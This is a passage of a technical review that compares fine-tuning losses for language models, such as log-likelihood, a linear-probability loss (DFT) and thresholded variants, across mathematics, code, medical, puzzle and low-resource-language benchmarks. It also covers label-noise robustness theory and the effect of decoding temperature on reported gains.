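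In Li and colleagues' runs, the linear-probability loss beats log-likelihood by between 4 points (LLaMA-3.1-8B) and 16 points (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B). The relative gains are more similar, with scores 1.6 to 1.9 times those from log-likelihood in all four models. LLaMA-3.1-8B still gets only about one answer in ten right, although its mean token probability on this data is close to that of the Qwen models. A better loss evidently can't make up for mathematical ability that the base model lacks.

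Standard SFT, which uses log-likelihood, made some models worse on the harder tests. In Li and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.04% before fine-tuning on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Log-likelihood lowered the score to 2.70%, while the linear-probability loss raised it to 8.75%. The AIME has only 30 problems, each answered 16 times, so these scores correspond to 29, 13 and 42 correct answers out of 480. The overall average gives the AIME the same weight as Math500, which has 500 problems, so small differences in that average are unreliable. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average is 1.65 points higher with the thresholded loss than with the linear-probability loss, but about four-fifths of this lead comes from AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

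Neither team reports how much the results vary between training runs. Wu and colleagues give two averages for DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 31.58% and 30.67%, for what appears to be the same experiment, so a variation of about a point is plausible. DFT's lead over standard SFT is far larger, at roughly 13 points. The lead persisted with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. The same model then reached 32.90% with DFT and 16.87% with standard SFT.

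Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT, which compares each probability with that of a reference model, also works on this data. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it scored higher than DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.60% against 37.15%) and lower on the other four models.

On most benchmarks, DFT needed only 10 to 20 updates to beat the best score SFT reached in the whole run. With 256 examples per update, this is 2,560 to 5,120 problems. A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from so few examples, so DFT was probably making better use of what Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already knew.

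Another of Wu and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They drew four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept the correct ones, about 140,000. These demonstrations contained little that was new to the model, since it had written them itself. Training on them with log-likelihood gave an average of 23.97%, while DFT gave 35.43%. DFT also did better than GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, which gave 32.00%.

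In theory, the losses should differ greatly in this case. When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the log-likelihood gradient is zero on average because the model's probabilities already match the data. With log-likelihood, the model can therefore learn only from the removal of wrong answers. The linear-probability loss also sharpens the model's distribution, which can raise accuracy by itself.

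### Which tokens make the difference

In mathematics, nearly all of the gain seems to come from discarding the least likely tokens, and the weighting of the others seems to matter little. Li and colleagues' thresholded loss and the linear-probability loss weight the tokens above p = 0.2 very differently, yet their average scores are within 0.8 points of each other for three of the four models.

Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by their probability under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning and used percentiles as cut-offs. In some runs they trained only on tokens above a cut-off, and in others only on tokens below it. They tested both approaches with log-likelihood, the linear-probability loss, and log(1 − p), which pushes hardest on the tokens that are already most likely under the model.

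Training on only unlikely tokens sharply reduced accuracy under all three losses. When training used every token, log-likelihood did worst, and most of its deficit came from the least likely 10% of tokens. All three losses did best when training used only the most likely 10%, and clearly beat ordinary SFT on the full data.

This last result is odd if the purpose of SFT is to teach the content of the demonstrations. The mean token probability on this data is 0.80, so the top tenth must consist of tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly, and few of them can belong to reasoning steps that it would have got wrong. Training on them could still make the model more decisive, or more consistent in how it lays out and ends an answer, since AdamW would amplify the tiny gradients enough to produce such changes. Li and colleagues do not investigate what the model learns from these tokens.

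They conclude that unlikely tokens "act primarily as noise to the strong model". But training on a token can lower accuracy even when the token isn't wrong. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after training were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to separate the tokens essential to an answer from those that other wording could replace. Qwen3-4B-Base gave most of the essential tokens a high probability, and most low-probability tokens were replaceable.

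Liu and colleagues then compared training only on tokens above a probability threshold with training only on those below it. Training on the likely tokens beat standard SFT at every threshold they tried, and training on the unlikely tokens did worse. This agrees with the percentile experiment, which used different training data. But accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, declined slightly as the threshold rose. Liu and colleagues suspect the threshold was removing rare names and terms. Most unlikely tokens may be dispensable, but a few can carry the knowledge that a demonstration was meant to teach.

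Li and colleagues also varied α in the power family from 0.1 to 10. On mathematics, accuracy rose as the loss became less convex, until α was about 1, and then stayed level as the loss became concave. They summarise this as more concave losses giving better accuracy, but the curve they describe shows no gain beyond α = 1. The levelling off fits the threshold results, because the least likely tokens already have very little weight at α = 1. On the keyboard-character puzzles, accuracy was highest at α = 0.1 and fell quickly as α approached 1.

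On the puzzles, the lowest α in the sweep worked best, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a small positive α to log-likelihood.

### Code, images and model size

Base models are also trained on a lot of code. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 75,000 programming instructions and tested it on four sets of short programming problems. Its average score rose from 63.6% to 74.7% with log-likelihood and to 77.8% with the linear-probability loss. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself, and the linear-probability loss added 3.1 points over log-likelihood.

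Wu and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 general chat responses instead. On HumanEval, a standard test of short Python functions, log-likelihood lowered its score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which used more relevant training data, log-likelihood raised the score from 61.6% to 80.4%, well above what DFT achieved with the loosely related chat data. Across eight programming languages, DFT beat log-likelihood by 2.6 to 4.7 points on the three models Wu and colleagues tested.

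The gains were smaller on mathematics problems that include images. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, DFT scored 37.54% on MathVerse, compared with 35.66% for SFT. The scores were 22.30% and 21.02% on MathVision, and 23.71% and 23.33% on WeMath. The 0.38-point difference on WeMath is too small to mean much without error estimates.

A larger model usually has a stronger prior, so according to the continuum, the linear-probability loss should help it more. Li and colleagues trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the mathematics data and report that the linear-probability loss's advantage over log-likelihood grew with each increase in size. They show these results only in a graph, and they used lower learning rates for the two largest models.

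The specialised models don't follow this trend. In Li and colleagues' runs, the advantage of the linear-probability loss falls from 15.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 13.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the replication it falls from 16.2 to 13.5, and in Wu and colleagues' runs it is about 13.5 for both. The two models' mean token probabilities are 0.80 and 0.81, so size doesn't seem to increase the advantage when the strength of the prior stays about the same. This is expected if the advantage depends on the strength of the prior.

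### Medical questions

Li and colleagues chose medicine to represent middling priors. They trained on 23,000 medical questions with written reasoning and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* also repeated this experiment, with some different models and 16 sampled answers per question instead of a single answer at temperature 0.

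| Source | Base model | Log-likelihood | Linear probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 37.99 | 36.29 | −1.70 |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.23 | 45.89 | −1.34 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.13 | 35.02 | −0.11 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.56 | 33.83 | +0.27 |
| *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 32.99 | 36.47 | +3.48 |
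| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.41 | 38.60 | −8.81 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.54 | 37.31 | +0.77 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.36 | 47.42 | +7.06 |

In Li and colleagues' runs, the averages differ by less than two points in either direction. They call these differences well within statistical variation and advise developers in this position to improve their data instead of changing the loss.

The two losses differ much more on individual tests than on average. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, the linear-probability loss scored 44.87% on the medical part of GPQA, against 32.05% for log-likelihood, but only 42.21% against 52.27% on one version of MedBullets, a set of clinical exam questions. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, it led by 14 points on the GPQA part and trailed by 10 on MedBullets. The GPQA part seems to have only 78 questions, judging by its scores, but the linear-probability loss did better on it with all four models. The two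 losses may well produce models with different strengths that cancel out in the average.

The replication makes it harder to treat the losses as interchangeable when the prior is middling. In it, LLaMA-3.2-3B does better with the linear-probability loss, and LLaMA-3.1-8B does better with log-likelihood by almost nine points. The dataset is the same, so the prior can't have changed much, and the results must differ mainly because of details of training and evaluation. For example, the learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was two and a half times as high as the one Li and colleagues used. "No obvious winner" is a fair summary of the two studies taken together, but that doesn't mean the choice of loss is unimportant for a particular model.

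Qwen2.5-7B is a special case because it scored 48.48% before fine-tuning, higher than after training with either loss. The linear-probability loss has the better result here because it lowered the score less.

### Puzzles, low-resource languages and new facts

With weak priors, the results are even more one-sided than in mathematics. Li and colleagues generated 40,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples of the keyboard-character puzzles. The table shows the percentage of exact answers and the Jaro–Winkler similarity, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for matching characters.

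| Base model | Exact, log-likelihood | Exact, linear probability | Similarity before | Similarity, log-likelihood | Similarity, linear probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.08 | 0 | 41.89 | 44.39 | 2.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.34 | 0 | 30.17 | 43.59 | 10.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0 | 35.32 | 32.98 | 8.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0 | 44.92 | 82.48 | 10.15 |

Of the four models, only Qwen2.5-7B, which had the strongest prior, learned to solve a useful share of the puzzles when trained with log-likelihood. Log-likelihood was the better loss for the other three, but they still solved almost none, so developers can't rely on it to teach the task to a model with such a weak prior.

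The linear-probability loss made the models worse at the task, lowering their similarity from between 30 and 45 to 10 or less. If its gradients had only been too small, similarity would have stayed near where it started. Li and colleagues explain that the loss gives too much weight to unreliable tokens with high probability and so reinforces errors. This can't be quite right, because every loss in the family raises the probability only of demonstrated tokens, and in computer-generated puzzles those are correct.

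More likely, the model collapsed to a fixed response. A few demonstrated tokens, such as common letters or the marker that ends the answer, are easier to predict than the rest. They receive almost all of the weight, AdamW enlarges their small gradients, and the model learns to produce them regardless of the puzzle. There is a hint of this in the table, where LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have exactly the same similarity, 10.15, over 20,000 puzzles. Two such different models are unlikely to get the same score unless both gave the same answer every time, though the table may instead contain a copying error.

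Low-resource languages are a more practical example. Li and colleagues trained two models on 95,000 instructions in Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and tested them on translated exam questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B improved from an average of 7.1% to 16.1% with log-likelihood and to 11.5% with the linear-probability loss. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7.7% to 16.2% and 13.3%, respectively. Log-likelihood was better for both models in every language, though by only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B in Wolof.

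Unlike on the puzzles, the linear-probability loss improved the average, but the scores are very low. Most of the questions have about ten options, so random guessing would get roughly one in ten right, and both models started below that. They must often have failed to give a valid answer. Part of the difference between the losses may therefore come from how quickly a model learns the expected answer format rather than how well it learns the language.

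Wu and colleagues found that their method, DFT, lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Accuracy fell from 31.24% to 30.14% with DFT but rose to 36.62% with SFT. The researchers attribute the drop to DFT reinforcing answers to which the model already assigns high probability, and they recommend standard SFT for teaching facts.

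A simple explanation is that DFT gives the least weight to the questions from which the model has the most to learn, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually gives the correct answer a low probability. This model could already answer almost a third of the questions, so the case is much less extreme than the puzzles. A developer can't assume that the linear-probability loss is safe just because the base model has some ability in the domain.

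### General instruction data

Many developers fine-tune on a broad mixture of requests, for which prior strength is harder to judge. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 140,000 general instructions and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges which of two responses is better. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the model trained with the linear-probability loss won 41.0% of the comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion.

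They present this as covering the whole continuum in a single domain, with only model size changing. But the learning rate also fell by a factor of 50 between the smallest and the largest model. They also don't report mean token probabilities for this data, so the only evidence that the 3-billion-parameter model is at the weak end is that log-likelihood won, which is the result the continuum is supposed to predict.

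Liu and colleagues independently tested newer models and models that had already been instruction-tuned. They trained on 2,000 general instructions that a reward model had scored highly, and averaged scores on five benchmarks for science, mathematics and following precise instructions. Their own method, ProFit, is a thresholded log-likelihood loss.

| Model | Before | Log-likelihood | DFT | ProFit |
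|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.67 | 28.51 | 30.20 | 31.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.92 | 41.39 | 50.30 | 52.33 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.08 | 51.20 | 56.38 | 58.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.07 | 28.03 | 27.10 | 28.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.07 | 26.70 | 22.38 | 27.04 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 21.65 | 20.77 | 20.87 | 22.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 47.18 | 46.37 | 45.59 | 46.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.71 | 52.88 | 53.26 | 54.88 |

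DFT beats log-likelihood on all three Qwen3 models and loses to it on OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead is largest on Qwen3-4B-Base, mostly because log-likelihood lowered that model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 82.50% to 55.43%, while DFT raised it to 87.83%. GSM8K accounts for almost three-quarters of the difference between the two averages. On a separate set of general tasks, such as common-sense questions and code, the same model scored higher with log-likelihood (70.87%) than with DFT (67.18%).

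Neither loss kept the instruction-tuned models' average score at its original level. Both made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct better at school arithmetic but worse at following precise instructions, where its score fell from 69.29% to 61.95% with log-likelihood and to 60.28% with DFT. DFT's small gradients on unlikely tokens didn't preserve this skill, which the model had gained from earlier tuning. A developer who starts from a similar model has good reason to include the original model in the comparison.

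DFT also scored lower than log-likelihood on GPQA-Diamond with all eight models. This resembles its failure on Natural Questions, since both tests depend on specific knowledge. But several GPQA scores are well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so these models often didn't give an answer that could be graded.

ProFit beat DFT on all eight models, whereas Li and colleagues found little difference between the thresholded and linear-probability losses on mathematics. ProFit's lead may be partly due to tuning, because Liu and colleagues designed the method and tried several thresholds. ProFit's average was never far below log-likelihood's, even on the models where DFT did badly.

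### Reversals within one model or dataset

Llama-3.1-8B produced one of two results that are hard to reconcile with any simple rule for choosing a loss by model or domain. After training on NuminaMath, it scored higher on Math500 with the linear-probability loss (DFT) than with log-likelihood, by 25.29% to 17.59% in Li and colleagues' experiment and by 27.44% to 16.85% in Wu and colleagues'. After training on Liu and colleagues' general instructions, it scored lower on Math500 with DFT than with log-likelihood, at 17.65% against 24.75%.

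The other reversal occurred with demonstrations from OpenR1-Math, a dataset of long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which RL had trained to reason. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* used 15,000 problems from this dataset. It reports that log-likelihood reached 40.55% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and linear probability only 32.20%. Linear probability did better for the two smaller models, with 39.00% against 19.71% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 31.23% against 18.31% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Wu and colleagues found the same order as in the smaller models when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 45,000 OpenR1-Math problems for three passes. SFT reached 29.16% and DFT 38.19%. The better data raised the SFT result by about as much as DFT had gained on the original data.

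Among Li and colleagues' mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the highest mean token probability, so it should be one of the safest cases for the linear-probability loss. But with that loss it did worse than the smaller model in its family, which is unusual, and worse than it had done on NuminaMath. One possible explanation is a failed training run, which only repeating the run with different random seeds could confirm.

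Both reversals could still fit the continuum, because prior strength depends on both the model and the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B may predict NuminaMath solutions well and the general instructions badly, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B may assign low probability to DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. Neither replication reports the mean token probability on its training data, so this is a guess. A test would also have to account for errors in the demonstrations, since Li and colleagues reversed the ranking of the losses on OpenBookQA just by adding wrong answers.

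## Whether noise in the data, not the prior, explains the gains

Li and colleagues attribute the gains on mathematics to the prior. In their view, a model that already predicts the demonstrations well improves most when training reinforces its existing predictions. Another possible explanation is that the demonstrations contain many tokens that aren't worth learning, such as mistakes and arbitrary wording, and the linear-probability loss does better simply because it gives them little weight.

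If the prior explains the gains, the linear-probability loss should still outperform log-likelihood when a model with a strong prior is trained on clean data, whereas if noise explains them, the advantage should disappear. The main experiments don't include this combination, because the puzzles have weak priors and error-free answers, while mathematics has strong priors and long solutions from many sources. Li and colleagues test it in an appendix.

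### A strong prior with clean labels

Ai2's *OpenBookQA* has 4,957 training and 500 test questions on elementary science, all multiple-choice. Each question has four options, according to the benchmark catalogue CodeSOTA, so guessing gets about 25% right. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for one pass over the data, once with the original answers, which they call "essentially noise-free", and once with wrong answers added. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

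| Base model | Before | Clean, log-likelihood | Clean, linear probability | Noisy, log-likelihood | Noisy, linear probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.2 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |

With clean labels, log-likelihood does better than linear probability for both models, although both answered more than 80% of the questions correctly before training. The margin is 24 questions out of 500 at 7 billion parameters but only 8 at 14 billion, which could be chance. A strong prior evidently isn't enough to give the linear-probability loss an advantage. Wrong labels reverse the ranking for the same models and questions.

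To fit these results into their continuum, Li and colleagues call the clean case "model-weak" and the noisy case "model-strong". They reason that clean labels put the task in the classical setting, where log-likelihood should do best, and that wrong labels resemble the flaws in pretraining and reasoning data. But by their own measure of prior strength, the mean token probability, wrong labels make the prior weaker. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.80 and each wrong letter 0.067. Changing 10% of the labels then lowers the mean from 0.80 to 0.73. The linear-probability loss therefore does better when the mean is lower, which is the opposite of what the continuum predicts. On their project page, Li and colleagues advise developers to estimate the base model's confidence in the target tokens and choose which losses to try accordingly. For OpenBookQA with its original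 labels, this advice would have favoured the loss that did worse.

The fall to 27% under log-likelihood is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues call the noise small, but they don't report its rate or how they chose the wrong answers, even in the version published at ICML. A small amount of random noise shouldn't have this effect. With the probabilities above and 10% wrong labels, the average push on the right letter's logit under log-likelihood is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10, so training should still make the right answer more likely. At 20% noise the average push is zero, and the right letter stays well ahead of the others. The models saw each question only once, so the fall probably doesn't come from memorising individual wrong labels, which is a known danger when a network sees the same data many times.

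A noise rate close to 75% would explain the collapse, because the labels would then contain almost no information about the right answer. But that is a lot of noise, and it would be surprising for the 14-billion-parameter model to improve from 82.2% to 91.6% on such labels, whichever loss was used. Training may instead have become unstable, or the wrong labels may have followed a pattern. The experiment shows that noise can determine which loss performs better, but not how much noise this takes. Repeating it at several known noise rates would show that.

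Noise alone may not be enough to cause a reversal, either. The instructions in low-resource languages probably come closest to combining a weak prior with noisy data, since long written responses contain many arbitrary word choices. Log-likelihood still performed better there.

### What the gradient-flow theorem requires

Li and colleagues' theorem about the two ends of the continuum also depends on noise. It assumes that each context has exactly one true next token, and the noise rate is the share of contexts where the demonstration shows a different one. The aim is to reduce the chance of sampling a token other than the true one from the model.

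At the weak end, the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. At the strong end, the probabilities of the true and demonstrated tokens add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. The proof idealises the network's features so that every logit can move freely. It also leaves out any influence of one context on another, and therefore generalisation. It compares the losses only at the first instant of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

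Under these assumptions, the effect of each loss follows from the logit gradients of the power family. Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. If the demonstrated token is the true one, its probability p grows at the rate

p^(1+α) × (1 − 2p + S)

The bracket equals (1 − p)² plus the squares of the other probabilities, so it is positive whenever p is below 1. Log-likelihood (α = 0) gives p times the bracket, and the linear-probability loss (α = 1) gives p² times the bracket. Log-likelihood therefore raises p faster on every correctly labelled token, whether the prior is strong or weak.

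If the demonstrated token is wrong and has probability w, the true token's probability p changes at the rate

p × w^α × (S − p − w)

When the model favours the true token, this bracket is negative, so training does damage. The linear-probability loss multiplies the damage by w, which reduces it to a tenth if w is 0.1. (If the model strongly favours some third token, the bracket is positive, and even a wrong demonstration helps the true token by taking probability from the third.)

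The linear-probability loss can therefore do better overall only by limiting the damage from wrong tokens, and the noise rate has to be high enough for this to outweigh its slower progress on correct ones. At the end of the proof, Li and colleagues state that the noise rate must exceed |A|/(|A| + B), where |A| is the average amount by which the linear-probability loss is behind on correct tokens and B is the average amount by which it is ahead on wrong ones. The informal theorem in their main text omits this condition.

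The next table gives the resulting thresholds for a vocabulary of three tokens, where the two wrong tokens have equal probabilities and appear equally often as errors.

| True token's probability | Noise rate above which linear probability is ahead | Noise rate above which log-likelihood lowers the true token's probability | Noise rate above which linear probability lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
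| 0.50 | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 5.3% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 5% | 67% |

In this model, the linear-probability loss beats log-likelihood only when the data contain some noise, however strong the prior is. A stronger prior greatly reduces the amount of noise required, so the two explanations are complementary. At a probability of 0.95, three wrong tokens in a thousand are enough. This would fit mathematics, where the base models give most tokens a high probability and even a few bad tokens could matter.

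A weakness of the speed comparison is that it assumes the same learning rate for both losses. With clean labels, the error in the theorem is the linear-probability loss itself, apart from a constant. Its gradient gives the direction of steepest descent, so for steps of equal length no other loss can reduce the error faster at the first instant. Log-likelihood reduces the error faster in the proof because its gradients are larger. At the weak end, when all tokens have the same probability, this accounts for the whole difference, because both losses push in the same direction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the log-likelihood gradient is then 100,000 times larger. AdamW would cancel most of that difference in size, so the theorem can't explain why log-likelihood did so much better on the puzzles.

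The last two columns of the table are more reliable because they show the direction of change, which doesn't depend on the step size. If a model gives the true token a probability of 0.80 and more than 20% of the demonstrations are wrong, log-likelihood lowers that probability to match the data, whereas the linear-probability loss raises it as long as fewer than two-thirds are wrong.

The full theorem also has a technical condition that this pair of losses doesn't meet. For this pair, p times the difference between the slopes of the two losses equals p − 1. The theorem requires this quantity to stay above −c for p up to 0.55 and below −d for p from 0.55 to 0.95, with c less than 10d. Near p = 0, c must be at least about 1, but at p = 0.95, d must be less than 0.05, so c would have to be less than 0.5. Li and colleagues nevertheless apply the theorem to this pair. The direct calculation for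 three tokens gives the same kind of reversal, but the published proof doesn't establish it in general.

### Why the linear-probability loss tolerates uniform noise

The 67% in the last column is an instance of an older result about classifiers. In 2017 Ghosh and colleagues proved that a loss is robust to uniform label noise if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the model predicts. Noise is uniform, or symmetric, if it replaces the right label with each wrong one equally often.

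With K possible labels, the linear-probability losses are 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂ and so on. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these losses always add up to K − 1. If R is a model's expected loss on clean labels, its average loss over the wrong labels must be (K − 1 − R)/(K − 1). At a noise rate of ε, the expected loss is therefore

(1 − ε)·R + ε·(K − 1 − R)/(K − 1) = (1 − εK/(K − 1))·R + ε

This is a straight-line function of R, and it rises with R as long as ε is less than (K − 1)/K, which is 67% for three labels and 75% for four. Uniform noise below that limit therefore changes the size of the loss but not which model has the lowest loss. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted this robustness from the linear loss.

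For example, a question might have four options and labels that are wrong 40% of the time. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, and both divide the rest equally among the wrong answers.

| Probability of the right answer | Linear probability, clean | Linear probability, noisy | Log-likelihood, clean | Log-likelihood, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.42 |
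| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.11 |

Under the linear-probability loss, the more confident model has the lower loss with both clean and noisy labels. Under log-likelihood, it has the lower loss with clean labels but the higher loss with noisy ones, because its loss on each wrong label is 3.40. The log-likelihood loss is lowest at a probability of 0.6, the fraction of labels that are right.

OpenBookQA is close to the ideal case for this theorem, with four options and one right answer. When Li and colleagues added wrong labels, scores with the linear-probability loss fell by only 1.8 points at 14 billion parameters and 1.2 at 7 billion. But the theorem doesn't predict a collapse for log-likelihood. Both models in the example rank the right answer first, so a decoder that always picks the most likely option would get the question right with either. Matching the noise does harm when the decoder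 samples at temperature 1, as in the mathematics evaluations.

### Where the result stops applying to text

Errors in text are far from uniform. In a worked solution, a slip in adding 7 and 5 is much more likely to produce 13 than a comma or the word "Paris". *Me-Momentum Supplementary* (Bai and Liu, 2021) describes label noise with a transition matrix, which gives the probability that an example of one class carries the label of another. These probabilities can differ from example to example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the linear-probability loss would tolerate uniform noise up to 99.999%. If all the errors fall on one plausible token, the limit is 50%, and beyond that the loss is lowest when the model always predicts that token.

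The theorem also assumes a single right label, but text often has several acceptable continuations. It guarantees that noisy data lead to the same optimum as clean data with the same loss, but that optimum keeps only the most common continuation, so it excludes other acceptable continuations along with the noise.

Finally, the result describes the minimum of the loss, which a short fine-tuning run may never approach. Giving little weight to low-probability tokens protects the model from errors among them, but also prevents it from learning the correct ones. Noise tolerance is therefore useful only if the model already gives the right tokens a reasonable probability, which is another way its benefit depends on the prior.

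### What the unlikely tokens contain

Li and colleagues could reply that long reasoning demonstrations are always noisy, so a clean multiple-choice test is a poor guide to them. They write that they used losses that favour likely tokens because reasoning data is imperfect, and on their poster they list "noisy labels" and long reasoning traces among the features that distinguish language model fine-tuning from conventional supervised learning.

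The reply has some force if noise includes arbitrary choices. Suppose a dozen opening words are equally acceptable. If we draw the true token and the demonstrated token independently at random from those words, they will differ eleven times out of twelve, although neither is a mistake. By this definition, every long demonstration contains noise. But then noise is part of the explanation, and a measure of the prior alone can't predict which loss will work better. It also matters what the unlikely tokens are, because ignoring mistakes, ignoring style and ignoring unfamiliar reasoning have very different consequences.

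Most of the direct evidence suggests that unlikely tokens reflect style. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label tokens as replaceable ("trivial") or essential ("core"), and found that most low-probability tokens were trivial. The two groups' probability distributions differed significantly (p = 10⁻⁶). *Don't Force the Fit*, which proposes a bounded version of the log-likelihood loss, also reports that unlikely tokens in reasoning demonstrations are often stylistic or specific to one way of writing the solution. Wu and colleagues similarly found that connecting words and punctuation had the lowest probabilities after training.

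A significance test shows that two groups differ, but it doesn't measure how many unlikely tokens are dispensable. Liu and colleagues also use only two categories, and neither is for mistakes. A wrong number in a calculation affects whether the answer is correct, so Gemini might well have labelled it core.

The style explanation also needs a mechanism, because replaceable wording isn't obviously harmful to learn. Liu and colleagues argue that the gradients of replaceable tokens overshadow those of essential ones. They prove a lower bound on the size of a token's gradient that rises as the token's probability falls. But this doesn't establish that unlikely tokens have larger gradients than likely ones, since a likely token's gradient may be far above its own bound.

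They also tried to reduce dependence on one author's wording more directly, by training with three reference answers per question and the standard loss. This brought small gains on Math500, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 34.1% to 33.5%. Liu and colleagues blame conflicting gradients from the different answers. If overfitting to a single wording were the main problem with log-likelihood, more varied wording should have helped more consistently.

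The evidence that mistakes are the main cause is weaker. In *RealMath-Eval*, the average likelihood was 0.11 for human errors and 0.33 for model-written ones, so a cut-off of 0.2, as in Li and colleagues' thresholded loss, would probably catch more of the human errors. Responses with wrong final answers were also useful in Hou and colleagues' experiment, even under log-likelihood. A solution that states that 7 + 5 = 13 and then correctly subtracts 3 to get 10 contains one wrong token, and everything after it is sound reasoning from a false premise.

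Some unlikely tokens must belong to steps the model didn't know. After training with log-likelihood, LLaMA-3.1-8B still failed more than 90% of the mathematics problems, so the solutions surely contained many steps it couldn't have found. Yet it did better when Li and colleagues excluded tokens with probability below 0.2. A single pass over the data may teach so few of these steps that excluding them does little harm. The harm is easier to see with factual knowledge, as when DFT lowered accuracy on Natural Questions.

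One experiment on mathematics is hard to explain by ordinary noise. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did better when trained on only the most likely 10% of tokens than on any larger share. If noise were the whole problem, accuracy should have peaked once training excluded the bad tokens, then fallen as it excluded good ones too. The excluded 90% can't have been mostly bad, since the mean token probability over the whole dataset was 0.80.

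In the other experiment, by Wu and colleagues, DFT beat log-likelihood even on correct solutions that the model itself had written, so neither an unfamiliar author's style nor wrong final answers can explain the gain. The unlikely tokens in these solutions came mostly from random sampling. Part of the gain on mathematics may therefore come from sharpening the model's distribution, whether or not any of the suppressed tokens are errors.

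## Checking that a gain comes from the loss

If sharpening accounts for part of the gain on mathematics, the result of comparing two losses depends on how the evaluators generated answers with the trained models. The learning rate and the answer format can also create or hide a difference between the losses.

### Decoding temperature

A model's confidence in its top-ranked token affects its answers at temperature 1, but not with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Suppose two models rank the right token first at each of 500 positions in a solution, but one gives it a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.9999. At temperature 1, the first model produces the whole solution without an error 61% of the time and the second 95%. With greedy decoding, both always succeed.

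Li and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 in mathematics but used temperature 0 in medicine and on the puzzles. A sharper distribution therefore improves scores by itself only in mathematics, which is also the only one of the three domains where the linear-probability loss performed best.

Most later work also samples at temperature 1.0. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports 23.23% for standard SFT and 36.61% for DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, close to the original figures, but again from 16 runs at that temperature. *PriFT* (2026) uses greedy decoding for code but keeps temperature 1.0 for mathematics. Similar results from different teams therefore don't rule out a bias caused by the shared setting.

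*InfoSFT* includes a test with greedy decoding, on three of the base models that Wu and colleagues used and with the same amount of NuminaMath data. This table compares its Math500 scores, averaged over three seeds, with theirs.

| Base model | Decoding | Before | Log-likelihood | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Temperature 1.0 (Wu and colleagues) | 31.66 | 43.76 | 64.89 |
| | Greedy (*InfoSFT*) | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
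| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Temperature 1.0 (Wu and colleagues) | 40.12 | 53.96 | 68.20 |
| | Greedy (*InfoSFT*) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Temperature 1.0 (Wu and colleagues) | 1.86 | 16.85 | 27.44 |
| | Greedy (*InfoSFT*) | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

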